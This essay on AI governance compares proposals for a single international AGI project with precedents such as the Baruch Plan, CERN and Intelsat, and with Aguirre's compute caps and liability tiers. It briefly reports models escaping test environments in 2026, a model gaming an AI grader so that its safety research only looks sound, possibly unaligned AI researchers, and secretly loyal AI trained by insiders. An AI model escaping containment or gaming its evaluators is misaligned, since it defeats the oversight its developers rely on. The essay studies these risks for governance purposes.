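The project could encrypt the model weights and split the key among the nine founders, so that nobody can unlock the weights unless at least six founders agree. It could do this with Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key as one point on a polynomial curve of degree five and gives each founder a different point on the same curve. Any six points are enough to work out the curve and find the key, while five points fit every possible key and so reveal nothing about it.

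This would protect a stored model better than one in daily use. Ordinary chips have to hold the weights in readable form to run a model, so once the founders had unlocked the weights, whoever controlled the data centre might be able to copy them. MacAskill proposes the scheme only if it is technically feasible.

The other safeguard is a kill switch in the project's data centres that the leaders of every founding country could use. If each of them could use it alone, New Zealand could stop a trillion-dollar training run that the other eight supported. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy them if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. This is a weaker threat because the Netherlands, for example, could withdraw its share of the computing power but couldn't shut down the rest.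 The threat would be weaker still once AGI exists and can run on fewer chips than it took to train.

### What people mean by "a CERN for AI"

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the phrase for a plan almost as ambitious as MacAskill's. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wants many countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. It would work in four overlapping steps:

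- design and build highly secure chips and data centres
- speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for making AI more capable
- take AI well beyond human intelligence while keeping it aligned with human values
- spread the benefits around the world, often through weaker versions of the model.

The order is meant to keep anyone from stealing or losing control of a powerful system before the defences are ready. AI would still advance during the first two steps, but the project's members would not yet pool their efforts to advance it. In the second step, companies would test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, which they rarely do now. Governments and the public would also help decide how much risk to accept before each increase in capability. Brundage gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as an example of such a limit.

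He thinks the United States would ideally lead from the start, with the rest of the Five Eyes, the chip-making countries and the EU involved early, and that the project can't put off the question of China for long. He suggests that the most serious decisions should need approval from more of the parties, but offers no voting formula. He also suggests that randomly chosen people might make some of these decisions, because they would have no company or country to favour.

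Brundage writes that competing with the project "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far the project has got. Its safety margin would come from being far ahead, since a careless competitor with much less talent and computing power couldn't catch up even by skipping every precaution. Members could commit resources gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. They could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed. Both methods address the problem in the race models that a developer that is careful alone falls behind. But until the project was far ahead, it would be another competitor in the race.

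The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) comes closer to an exclusive project. It proposes training frontier models in one central facility and sharing them with the outside under the supervision of a separate inspection agency. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could build up large amounts of computing power, and restrictions on chip imports would enforce this.

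Others use the name for something much smaller. Ho and colleagues model a safety-research body, the AI Safety Project, on CERN. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. It might work in parallel with industry and would not need a monopoly. Ho and colleagues worry mainly that AI companies may not give it enough access to their models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

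The same paper describes a different body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which might develop advanced AI or buy it from companies, then distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. Governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting safety rules. This incentive resembles the benefits MacAskill would give to countries in good standing, but the Collaborative does not include his ban.

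In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a laboratory that would make Europe a serious AI developer. The laboratory's mission would be to build trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would start with research and applications and might eventually push the limits of the most advanced systems. The founders would be countries from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

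CFG estimates that the laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is a small fraction of the trillion dollars that MacAskill expects a single training run to cost. At least a quarter of the laboratory's resources would go to basic research, such as studying what happens inside AI models. In some programmes, the laboratory would pay universities and companies to work on a problem. Its own staff would run the most sensitive programmes in secure buildings.

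Representatives of member countries would sit on the board, and companies could advise but not vote. As in MacAskill's main text, changes to operations or membership could require large majorities of both the full members and the founders, but CFG leaves the size of those majorities to later negotiations. CFG wants the board to set strategy but stay out of daily decisions, since governments might otherwise steer money towards their own industries.

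CFG's laboratory would not stop anyone else from building AGI, partly by design. CFG's report says that the world needs "multiple centers of innovation", which is nearly the opposite of the argument for a single project. A politician who supports "a CERN for AI" could therefore mean either a worldwide monopoly or a new European rival to OpenAI.

There are more proposals than these examples. The Simon Institute, a Swiss think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent ones, according to a reply in the online discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. The reply's writer says they used the chatbot Claude to write it, so the number needs checking against the catalogue. The writer also says that defenders of the idea usually don't distinguish between its versions.

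### The Baruch Plan

Governments considered a global monopoly over a dangerous technology once before. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. No country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

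The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American, and work out controls afterwards. It would not give up its veto or open its territory to far-reaching inspections, and it expected the United States and its friends to dominate the authority. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

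Brundage accepts that his idea is a lot like the Baruch Plan and could fail in the same way, but he points to some differences. Governments may be less attached to AI than to nuclear weapons because it began in private companies rather than a military programme. His project would cover only the most advanced AI, whereas Baruch's authority would have had power over the whole nuclear industry. The supply chain for advanced chips is also highly concentrated, with a single Dutch company, ASML, making one of the essential machines. North Korea, by contrast, managed to build nuclear weapons fairly cheaply.

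None of these differences removes the main Soviet objections. Under MacAskill's treaty, China would stop its own frontier training and buy a minority share in a body whose nine founders are the United States and its allies. Chinese leaders could object, as Soviet leaders did, that they would be giving up their programme while the Americans kept control of the only one left. Because China already has AI companies only months behind the leaders, it would have more to offer in a negotiation than the Soviet Union had in 1946, but also more to give up.

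### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone and to stop scientists leaving for the United States. Each member state has one vote in CERN's governing council. According to CFG, members commit to funding CERN for at least seven years, and it also admits associate members and observers, an arrangement CFG would copy. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

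CERN is evidence that governments can run an expensive laboratory together for decades, but it has never had the power to stop anyone else from building an accelerator. It has the world's largest because the cost has deterred others. The United States began building a bigger one in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 to save money.

Particle physics is also much easier to share than AGI research. If one country learns about a new particle before its neighbours, the neighbours lose some prestige but not their security or their industries. CERN can publish its results because hardly anyone could use them to cause harm. An AGI project would have to guard its most important results, and any member that took them home could become very rich or very powerful. CFG's plan for secure buildings and two tiers of membership already differs greatly from the original CERN, even though the laboratory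 it proposes would have no monopoly.

### Intelsat

Intelsat is a closer match because its technology was commercially valuable and politically sensitive. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a network alone, but it chose an international one, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and to reach developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve those countries.

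Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to set up a satellite communications system with other nations. In 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

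Each country's votes depended on estimates of its telephone traffic, and the United States started with 60.1%. New members would reduce that share, but never below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could only delay them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

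This rule was safer for the allies than the one in MacAskill's draft treaty. Because Intelsat counted the 12.5% on top of the American votes, the United States could not pass an important decision alone, however many shares it held. A similar clause in the draft would give the allies the same protection.

The Americans got favourable terms partly because they promised to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, their share of the vote could not exceed 40%, and COMSAT began to hand over management. They gave up little by promising to share power later, because they had expected their technological lead to shrink and the decisions they cared most about came early.

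MacAskill's proposed treaty would also be temporary. It would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first, and permanent arrangements would then replace it. But Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow. A country that controlled superintelligence might also have no need to keep its promise. And the members could make their most important decisions during the five years after AGI.

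Intelsat never had the kind of monopoly that an AGI project would need. Its interim agreements did not allow members to set up regional systems, and it had very little competition in international satellite communications for over a decade. But the Soviet Union launched its own, much smaller system in 1971, and domestic networks, regional networks and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. Governments privatised it in 2001. Intelsat only lost customers to its competitors, whereas one careless competitor could defeat the purpose of an exclusive AGI project.

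Forethought describes several other differences:

- AGI would matter far more to armed forces. Militaries set up their own classified satellite systems, so Intelsat could largely leave secret work to them. The same AGI might be useful for both business and war, and this makes it harder to share.
- Governments were already closely involved with satellites, and the American government owned every launcher in the United States. Private companies own most advanced AI and nearly all the chips.
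- The United States now depends more on its allies. European governments in the 1960s thought about threatening to build a rival network, then realised they didn't have the technology. Today the Dutch and the Taiwanese supply things that American AI companies can't yet replace.

The last difference should help the allies get better terms than they got in 1964, but it may also slow the talks. The original agreement was signed two years after the American law passed, even though the United States negotiated with only a small group of countries, mostly its allies.

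### The designs side by side

Four of these proposals would have their own project build advanced general-purpose AI, and describe it fully enough to compare.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Brundage's "CERN for AI" | CFG's "CERN for AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all countries; the US and China might lead | Nine founders, all of them the US or its allies; others may buy in, including China | A growing group of countries and companies, ideally led by the US | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada, with partial members later |
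| Votes | No rule | By shares, with 52% for the US; two-thirds of votes and of founders for major decisions | No fixed rule; wider approval for serious decisions | Board of member countries; large majorities for strategic decisions, size undecided |
| Exclusive? | Yes | Yes, though it may license others | Not necessarily; it relies on a large lead | No |
| Compute limit for others | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP without permission | None | None |
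| Who builds | Its own scientists in one secure laboratory, or in a small network | One or more private companies under contract | Companies and governments pooling staff, chips and methods | Its own teams, with universities and companies |

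## Would one project be safer than several competing developers?

Supporters of a single AGI project expect that it would have no rivals to race against, could pause when its systems became dangerous, and would have only one set of model weights to guard. They also expect that no single country would control the result if several governments ran the project.

MacAskill, who designed Intelsat for AGI, favours an international project only tentatively. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), his colleagues Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider a closely related question, whether all Western developers (by which they mostly mean American ones) should merge. Their best guess is that a merger would do net harm because it would concentrate power. They are very unsure, but they think nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good.

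### Rivals and safety

In the race models, most of the danger comes from competitors cutting precautions to finish first, so a single project should remove most of it. Hadshar and Davidson doubt the effect would be so large, because regulation could reduce racing between companies, and teams inside a single project could still race each other. Competition can also reward safety. Rivals have a reason to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

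A commenter on a reposted version of the note, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, replied that AI companies had shown no such race to the top. The commenter said the companies had shared little safety research relevant to their products, and thought their safety policies were weak. Anthropic's 2026 policy supports both sides, since it promises to try to match rivals' better safeguards at similar cost but drops the old promise to pause. Competition seems to spread cheap safeguards and discourage expensive ones.

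A Western merger would also leave China in the race. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead and give the project more room to be careful. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that China might merge its own developers in response, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. An international project that included China would avoid much of this. MacAskill concedes that China is less likely to join his project than one led by the United Nations, and that this could lead to racing or conflict.

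### Time to stop

MacAskill wants the project to be able to slow down once AI systems can do research. In a footnote to Forethought's note, he explains that he expects these systems to do far more safety work than people can do now. If they did ten times as much each month, a six-month pause then would produce as much safety research as five years at today's rate.

These AI researchers might not be fully aligned. MacAskill thinks that if they were only around human level, people could control them or simply pay them. The plan is weak here because the project would depend on their safety work before anyone knew how far to trust it. A model that is very good at pleasing an AI grader, as GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly is, might produce safety research that only looks sound.

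A project without rivals could still be in a hurry. Members that had spent a trillion dollars would want their profits, and governments facing elections might want results sooner. Rules about when to resume work would help, but people would try to get around them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects that under a treaty capping training compute, companies with money at stake would work towards meeting the formal condition for raising the cap, whether or not the danger had passed. Others may try to keep the cap in place after it has stopped being useful. A project with a monopoly would have reasons to do both, since it would profit from its own progress and from the ban on everyone else.

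Outsiders also limit how long a pause can last. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. A country outside the agreement that had enough chips might therefore become a serious competitor during the kind of pause MacAskill has in mind, which would last a few months.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests how a project run by the US government could make itself stop. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for pausing, so that nobody had to decide at the last minute. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve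 each new model before training began.

That would be a real improvement on a company's promise to "strongly consider" pausing. But Congress could change the law, and a president who believed China was close would probably press the board hard. MacAskill's draft treaty would also leave the decision to pause largely to the US government.

### A single target for thieves

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model, or build on it, without the owner's safeguards. If several companies have similar models, a thief only needs to break into the least secure company. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them with, and probably help from government security agencies.

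A single project would also be a much more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson expect that it might provoke more serious and earlier attacks, before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than all the companies it replaced, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit. A government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require them to have it.

They conclude that a merger would probably keep the weights away from criminals and weaker states, because stealing them would be harder. But it might do little to stop China, which has great resources and would want the weights even more.

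An international project also has a security problem, which both sets of designers concede. MacAskill says involving more countries could make the project harder to secure, and Hausenloy and colleagues say including more nationalities may directly conflict with security. Theft would be especially damaging to a monopoly project because it could create the rival the monopoly was meant to prevent.

### Who would control the result?

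Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anyone planning it. Somebody has to choose the goals and rules the AGI will follow, and the obvious option is to give the project's governing board the final say. If alignment works and AGI soon leads to superintelligence, the board might then control a system that could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a competitor. The board could choose to give that power back, but nobody could force it to.

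For one developer to dominate everyone else, its AI would need to improve very fast, for a long time and without depending on anyone outside the project. Forethought thinks the evidence can't rule that out. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of a race could dominate everyone else at all.

Forethought argues that a private company is the least likely developer to end up in that position, because its government has an army, can monitor the company and can take it over. No one supervises a government in the same way. A coalition of governments would face even less outside resistance, since it would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer countries to oppose it. The argument for a coalition therefore depends on checks inside it. If one member government became authoritarian, the others could refuse to cooperate.

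Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project in which every country has a say, partly because it thinks the United States would reject the second. It also notes that going from one dictator to a hundred million citizens multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions of people to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten more. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. The comparison of numbers isn't very persuasive as an argument about fairness, because extending representation to all eight billion is the step that matters to people in India or Nigeria, who would have no vote in the coalition.

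Hadshar and Davidson are more worried about losing the checks that competition provides. A company with competitors has to sell its best systems to keep its customers, and its competitors have the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. A single project would have less reason to share its systems, and insiders might find it easier to train an AI that was secretly loyal to them. The project could promise to share access and accept oversight, but these would be its own policies, and it could drop them without going out of business. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from ignoring them once it had enough power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* also argues that having several projects could remove much of the concern.

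The safeguards in MacAskill's plan, a split encryption key and kill switches, are one attempt at an answer. *Should there be just one western AGI project* suggests another, which is to limit the project to initial training and safety tests while competing private companies adapt and sell the models. This would spread access more widely, but the project's staff would still see each new model before anyone else.

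### Committees and scientific variety

According to MacAskill, bureaucracy could make an international project fall behind its competitors, or make it incompetent enough to let AI take over. He proposes giving other governments a say in only a few decisions. But each decision left to the US government speeds up the project and weakens the check on American power, so his proposal can't fully solve both problems.

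Another drawback is the loss of independent research. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralising safety research could slow it down, because a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress. Their fallback, a small network of laboratories, would recover some of that variety. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, since nobody knows which will work. But a single director could still cancel any team, whereas today a researcher whose idea OpenAI rejects can take it to Anthropic.

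Brundage is more concerned about what developers lose by working apart. He compares AI development today to a world where one person has to put up each building alone, without enough time or expertise, because the law or mutual distrust keeps people from working together. Developers probably lose something whether they work apart or merge, since pooled expertise helps them carry out a good plan, but independent laboratories are most useful when the plan is wrong.

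### Five developers, each with a 5% risk

Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project would be safer only if its own risk was below 23%. Bureaucratic mistakes could therefore raise its risk to 20%, four times that of any one of the five developers, and it would still be safer than all five together.

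*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls development by several competing powers "global Russian roulette", in which the least cautious one may decide what happens to everybody. But the risk depends on the number of dangerous attempts, not the number of organisations. A single project that trained five systems, each with a separate 5% risk, would still face a combined risk of 23%. However, it could examine each system before starting the next, and stop if something looked wrong. Five competing developers can't do this together unless someone has the power to stop them all.

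Real failures are unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, and in 2026 models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. Suppose that some of each developer's 5% risk comes from a shared flaw, such as a standard training method that stops working on more capable models. If the flaw exists, all five developers fail. Otherwise they fail independently, at a rate that keeps each developer's total risk at 5%.

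The last column of the table adds the danger of concentrated power. It shows how much extra risk of a permanent dictatorship would cancel out the benefit of merging, if the single project also has a 5% risk of disaster and the dictatorship would be just as bad as a disaster.

| Part of each developer's 5% that comes from a shared flaw | Chance that at least one of the five causes a disaster | Extra risk of dictatorship that cancels the benefit |
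|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 19% |
| 2.5 points | 14% | 10% |
| 4 points | 9% | 4% |
| All 5 points | 5% | 0% |

If the developers would all fail together, merging them doesn't in itself reduce the risk, and any danger the merger adds would increase it. The single project would then have to be safer than one ordinary developer, not just safer than five combined. It might be, if it used the time it gained from having no rivals to find and fix the flaw the developers share. So the more likely the developers are to fail together, the more the argument for centralising depends on the project actually pausing.

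All of these calculations assume that a single bad system can cause a catastrophe and that good systems protect nobody. In the discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the reader defends roughly this view. The reader compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems, and argues that an aligned system may not offer much protection even if it arrives three months earlier, because attacking people is easier than defending them.

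One of the note's authors replies that "one good apple saves the bunch" is also plausible. A responsible developer could share an alignment method, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking AI, or show that careful development can be commercially viable. The author would prefer five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

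The answer depends heavily on which of these views is right. Suppose a single project has a 40% chance of solving alignment, and five competing developers each have the same chance, independently of one another. If one success is enough, the five developers have a 92% chance of a good outcome. If one failure is enough to cause a bad outcome, all five must succeed, and the chance of that is only 1%.

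The reader sees a 75% chance that a shared alignment solution would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, but doubts that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors. The author tentatively thinks that one good project would outweigh the bad ones at the time of writing and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. The note came out in December 2024, so some of those years have already passed.

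### A joint laboratory that leaves its rivals in place

A joint laboratory without exclusivity adds a competitor. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, called for a European laboratory with some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, which they thought it would need to compete with the leading companies by 2026. In the example with independent failures, a sixth developer with the same 5% risk would raise the total risk from 23% to 26%. A sixth developer with no risk would leave it at 23%, unless the other five changed their behaviour. They might copy its safer methods, but in most of the race models an extra competitor makes everyone less careful.

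The laboratory that Reddel and Pataki propose would be under much the same pressure as a company. They argue that it would avoid the companies' dangerous competition because it would serve society instead of shareholders. But they also say that this may be Europe's last chance to catch up, that waiting will make catching up more expensive, and that the laboratory should pay dividends from the models it sells.

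Some campaigners for binding limits call a "CERN for AI" a distraction because they think enforcement and political will are lacking, not research. A new laboratory appeals to politicians more than a prohibition does, so it could use up money and attention that the prohibition needs. The campaigners think the version that governments might plausibly fund would spend years catching up with the leading companies and do little for safety. They think merging those companies under a pause would help a great deal but is politically out of reach. They want governments to agree first on "red lines" that no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance. The nuclear precedent does not fit this order neatly, because the IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

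One answer is that an inspectorate isn't enough either. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage argues that an inspectorate would not prevent international crises over AI, and an article in Lawfare describes the difficulties nuclear and chemical-weapons inspectors have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. Inspectors can report cheating, but governments still have to decide how to respond. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national rules, an inspectorate and an agreement on chips with a joint project led by the United States. Hausenloy and colleagues also say that auditing could complement MAGIC.

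The best reply is that a joint laboratory can make a limit easier to trust. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that countries could raise their contributions in small, matching steps and hold back if they became worried. The more a country contributes, the less it has left for a secret project. For example, a country that owns a million advanced chips and commits 700,000 has at most 300,000 to use in secret.

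This works only if members contribute a large share of their chips and somebody knows how many chips each country has, so the laboratory would need the inspectorate that the campaigners want. Some campaigners would support a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause if governments offered one. The two sides therefore disagree more about what governments might accept than about what would be safe.

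### One country's project, or regulated companies?

A national project would probably be quicker to set up than an international one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US government might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct industry for national defence, to claim most of the necessary computing power. That could effectively ban other frontier training without nationalising any company, though experts dispute whether it would work. She takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

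An international project should be better at preventing a dictatorship, because other governments could object before it was too late. It would also have more legitimacy. MacAskill thinks the United States would gain too, because its allies would share the cost and could promise it a supply of chips. Researchers who didn't want to help one country dominate the rest might also be more willing to join.

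Forethought claims that the proposed international project would significantly reduce catastrophic risk compared with a US-only project, but doesn't estimate by how much. The United States would get its way on most decisions in either project, so the benefit depends on a few safeguards. The proposal also does less about the race with China, whose leaders might find an alliance that included the whole chip supply chain more threatening than the United States alone.

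Regulated companies would keep more of the variety and more of the outside checks. *Should there be just one western AGI project* describes several rules that could make such competition safer:

- A central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model.
- The leading company would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.
- It would also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

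The last rule would keep any company from getting far enough ahead to dominate the others. But it would also reduce the lead that a careful company could use for safety work, and it would give more people access to the weights of powerful models.

The reader who proposed the urn objects that giving one body the power to decide who may train which systems is already a form of centralisation. The note uses the word only for a single project that does all the initial training. The distinction matters for the concentration of power because several companies would still have the technology under a licensing body. A national regulator could therefore provide much of the benefit of pausing without creating a monopoly. But its authority would end at the border, and the note acknowledges that developers spread over several countries would be harder to regulate, which strengthens the argument for merging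 them.

Someone could reasonably prefer regulated competition now and a single project later, when one failure might be catastrophic, but changing from one to the other would be difficult. Forethought expects that if a private company came close to AGI, its government would step in and hastily set up a national project without its allies. That is a good reason to work out the details of an international project early, even for people who hope it will never be necessary.

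## What would it mean to build narrow AI instead of AGI?

A single project and regulated competition would both probably end with somebody building AGI. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* makes the strongest case for building other kinds of AI instead, with nobody building AGI for now. He would allow a general system if it lacked some other property that makes AGI dangerous, so his proposal depends on sorting AI systems by those properties.

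### Three properties

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and defines a strong form of each:

- A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so.
- It is strongly general if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones.
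- It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three properties. At present only humans do, and a machine that did could replace people outright. If one property is missing, people keep some control over the system. AlphaFold can only predict the shapes of molecules, and a chatbot that only answers questions leaves its user to act on the answers.

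The table applies Aguirre's definitions to real systems. Aguirre himself rates AlphaFold's generality and intelligence, the car's autonomy and generality, GPT-4's autonomy, generality, and intelligence, and the intelligence of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in late 2024.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Strong, if it drives as well as an expert |
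| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| o3 as a chatbot | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Claude Fable 5.2 as an agent | Strong | Strong | Disputed |

The last row is the hardest to classify. The days-long projects that Anthropic reports plainly show autonomy, but Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so whether it counts as intelligent depends on how many kinds of work "a broad range" covers. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, he knew of no system with all three properties at full strength, and his rules would mainly have stopped future products. In late 2026, they might also apply to products that companies already sell.

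### Compute, liability and licences

Aguirre would prohibit superintelligence with a hard limit on computation. He finds AGI harder to define, so he would discourage companies from building it by making them liable for harm and requiring them to prove it is safe.

The first measure is compute accounting, which would require developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. About 1,000 H100 chips can reach that speed, as can about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which together cost about $5 million. Developers would start with honest quarterly estimates and later supply figures that outsiders could verify cryptographically.

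The count would include more than the final training run. If a company trained a small model on a large model's answers, it would have to add the large model's training compute to the small model's total. If the small model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the large one took 9 × 10²⁶, the small model's total would be slightly over 9 × 10²⁶.

The second measure is a pair of caps, 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second while running. The total cap matches the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, and in March 2025 it was higher than the training compute of any existing model. The speed cap is meant to stop AI from working too fast for people to follow. A model like GPT-4 needs only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to write at the speed of human thought, so the cap would let it run much faster than that. But Aguirre estimates that o3, the best reasoning model of early 2025, spent 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP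 on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a hard reasoning test. At the capped speed, o3 would have needed 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle, about as long as a competent person takes.

A fixed cap on computation becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most advanced models improved at that rate, in five years 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁷ does now, and the cap would have to fall a hundredfold to have the same effect. He would let an international agency lower the cap, but admits that at this rate a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long.

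Liability is the third measure, and Aguirre thinks legislators could introduce it quickly, before regulators had written detailed standards. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody was careless, as the owner of a wild animal does in many countries. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could claim from any company responsible for the system and leave the companies to divide the bill. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, face criminal penalties.

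A developer could return to ordinary liability, in which a victim has to prove fault, by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. It could also do so by using at most a tenth of the compute allowed under the cap. These exemptions give companies a reason to build systems that are weak, narrow or passive.

Liability worked well in the race model, except that a company can't pay more than it owns. Personal liability helps overcome this limit because executives could also lose their own money and freedom. But Aguirre accepts that liability is poorly suited to preventing large-scale risks. He would let judges halt dangerous work before it caused harm. His fourth measure is regulation in five tiers, with the higher tiers requiring a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

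| Tier | Which systems | To train one | To release one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case that guarantees limits on the risk, human control and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
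| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

This scheme puts AlphaFold in RT-1, o3 in RT-2, and Fable 5.2 in RT-2 or RT-3. AGI below the caps would remain legal for a developer that could guarantee its safety. Aguirre expects that nobody can guarantee this yet, and hopes that companies will stop trying to build AGI until they can. The caps apply even to harmless systems, but most narrow AI is far below them. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, so the total cap would allow a model trained with five million times as much compute as AlphaFold.

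In Aguirre's example of how to begin, the American government would ask companies to stop any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP and urge other countries to do the same, warning them that it might lift the pause if they refused. A registry and rules for chips would follow in the US, and then a treaty with China and the other countries that host advanced AI chip-making.

### What companies could still build

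Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI. He compares them to a chainsaw, which can hurt someone but isn't inherently unsafe the way a pet tiger is. He would like developers to combine several limited models with ordinary software in ways that people can follow. A drug company might use one model to propose molecules and another to predict which are toxic, then have chemists choose what to test. The combined system could be very capable even if no single part came close to AGI. Developers could also spend half their compute budget on a general model and the other half on making it superhuman in a few fields.

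People would still make the important decisions. If a system acted on its own, its makers would have to guarantee limits on its behaviour. For Aguirre, this means stating the probability of failure and justifying the estimate. The most ambitious way to bring that probability close to zero is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can now do this for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them verify much larger programs.

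ARIA, a British government research agency, has pursued something similar in a programme directed by David Dalrymple, who describes it as using general-purpose AI to construct "guaranteeable domain-specific AI systems" for high-risk uses. In an interview on the programme's change of direction, ARIA (2025) explained that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded expectations. The programme had been about to choose a team for its next phase of machine-learning research, but its leaders thought they would probably choose none. A strict ban on general AI might be self-defeating, since it would rule out the models Dalrymple wants to use to build the safe, specialised ones.

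Tool AI would leave serious problems. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* that describes tool AI, discusses chemical weapons, impersonation, lost jobs and personalised manipulation. Its answer to whether society can manage such powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". Aguirre is more hopeful about systems no stronger than the best of early 2025. He would restrict the publication of powerful models' weights because users can remove the safeguards.

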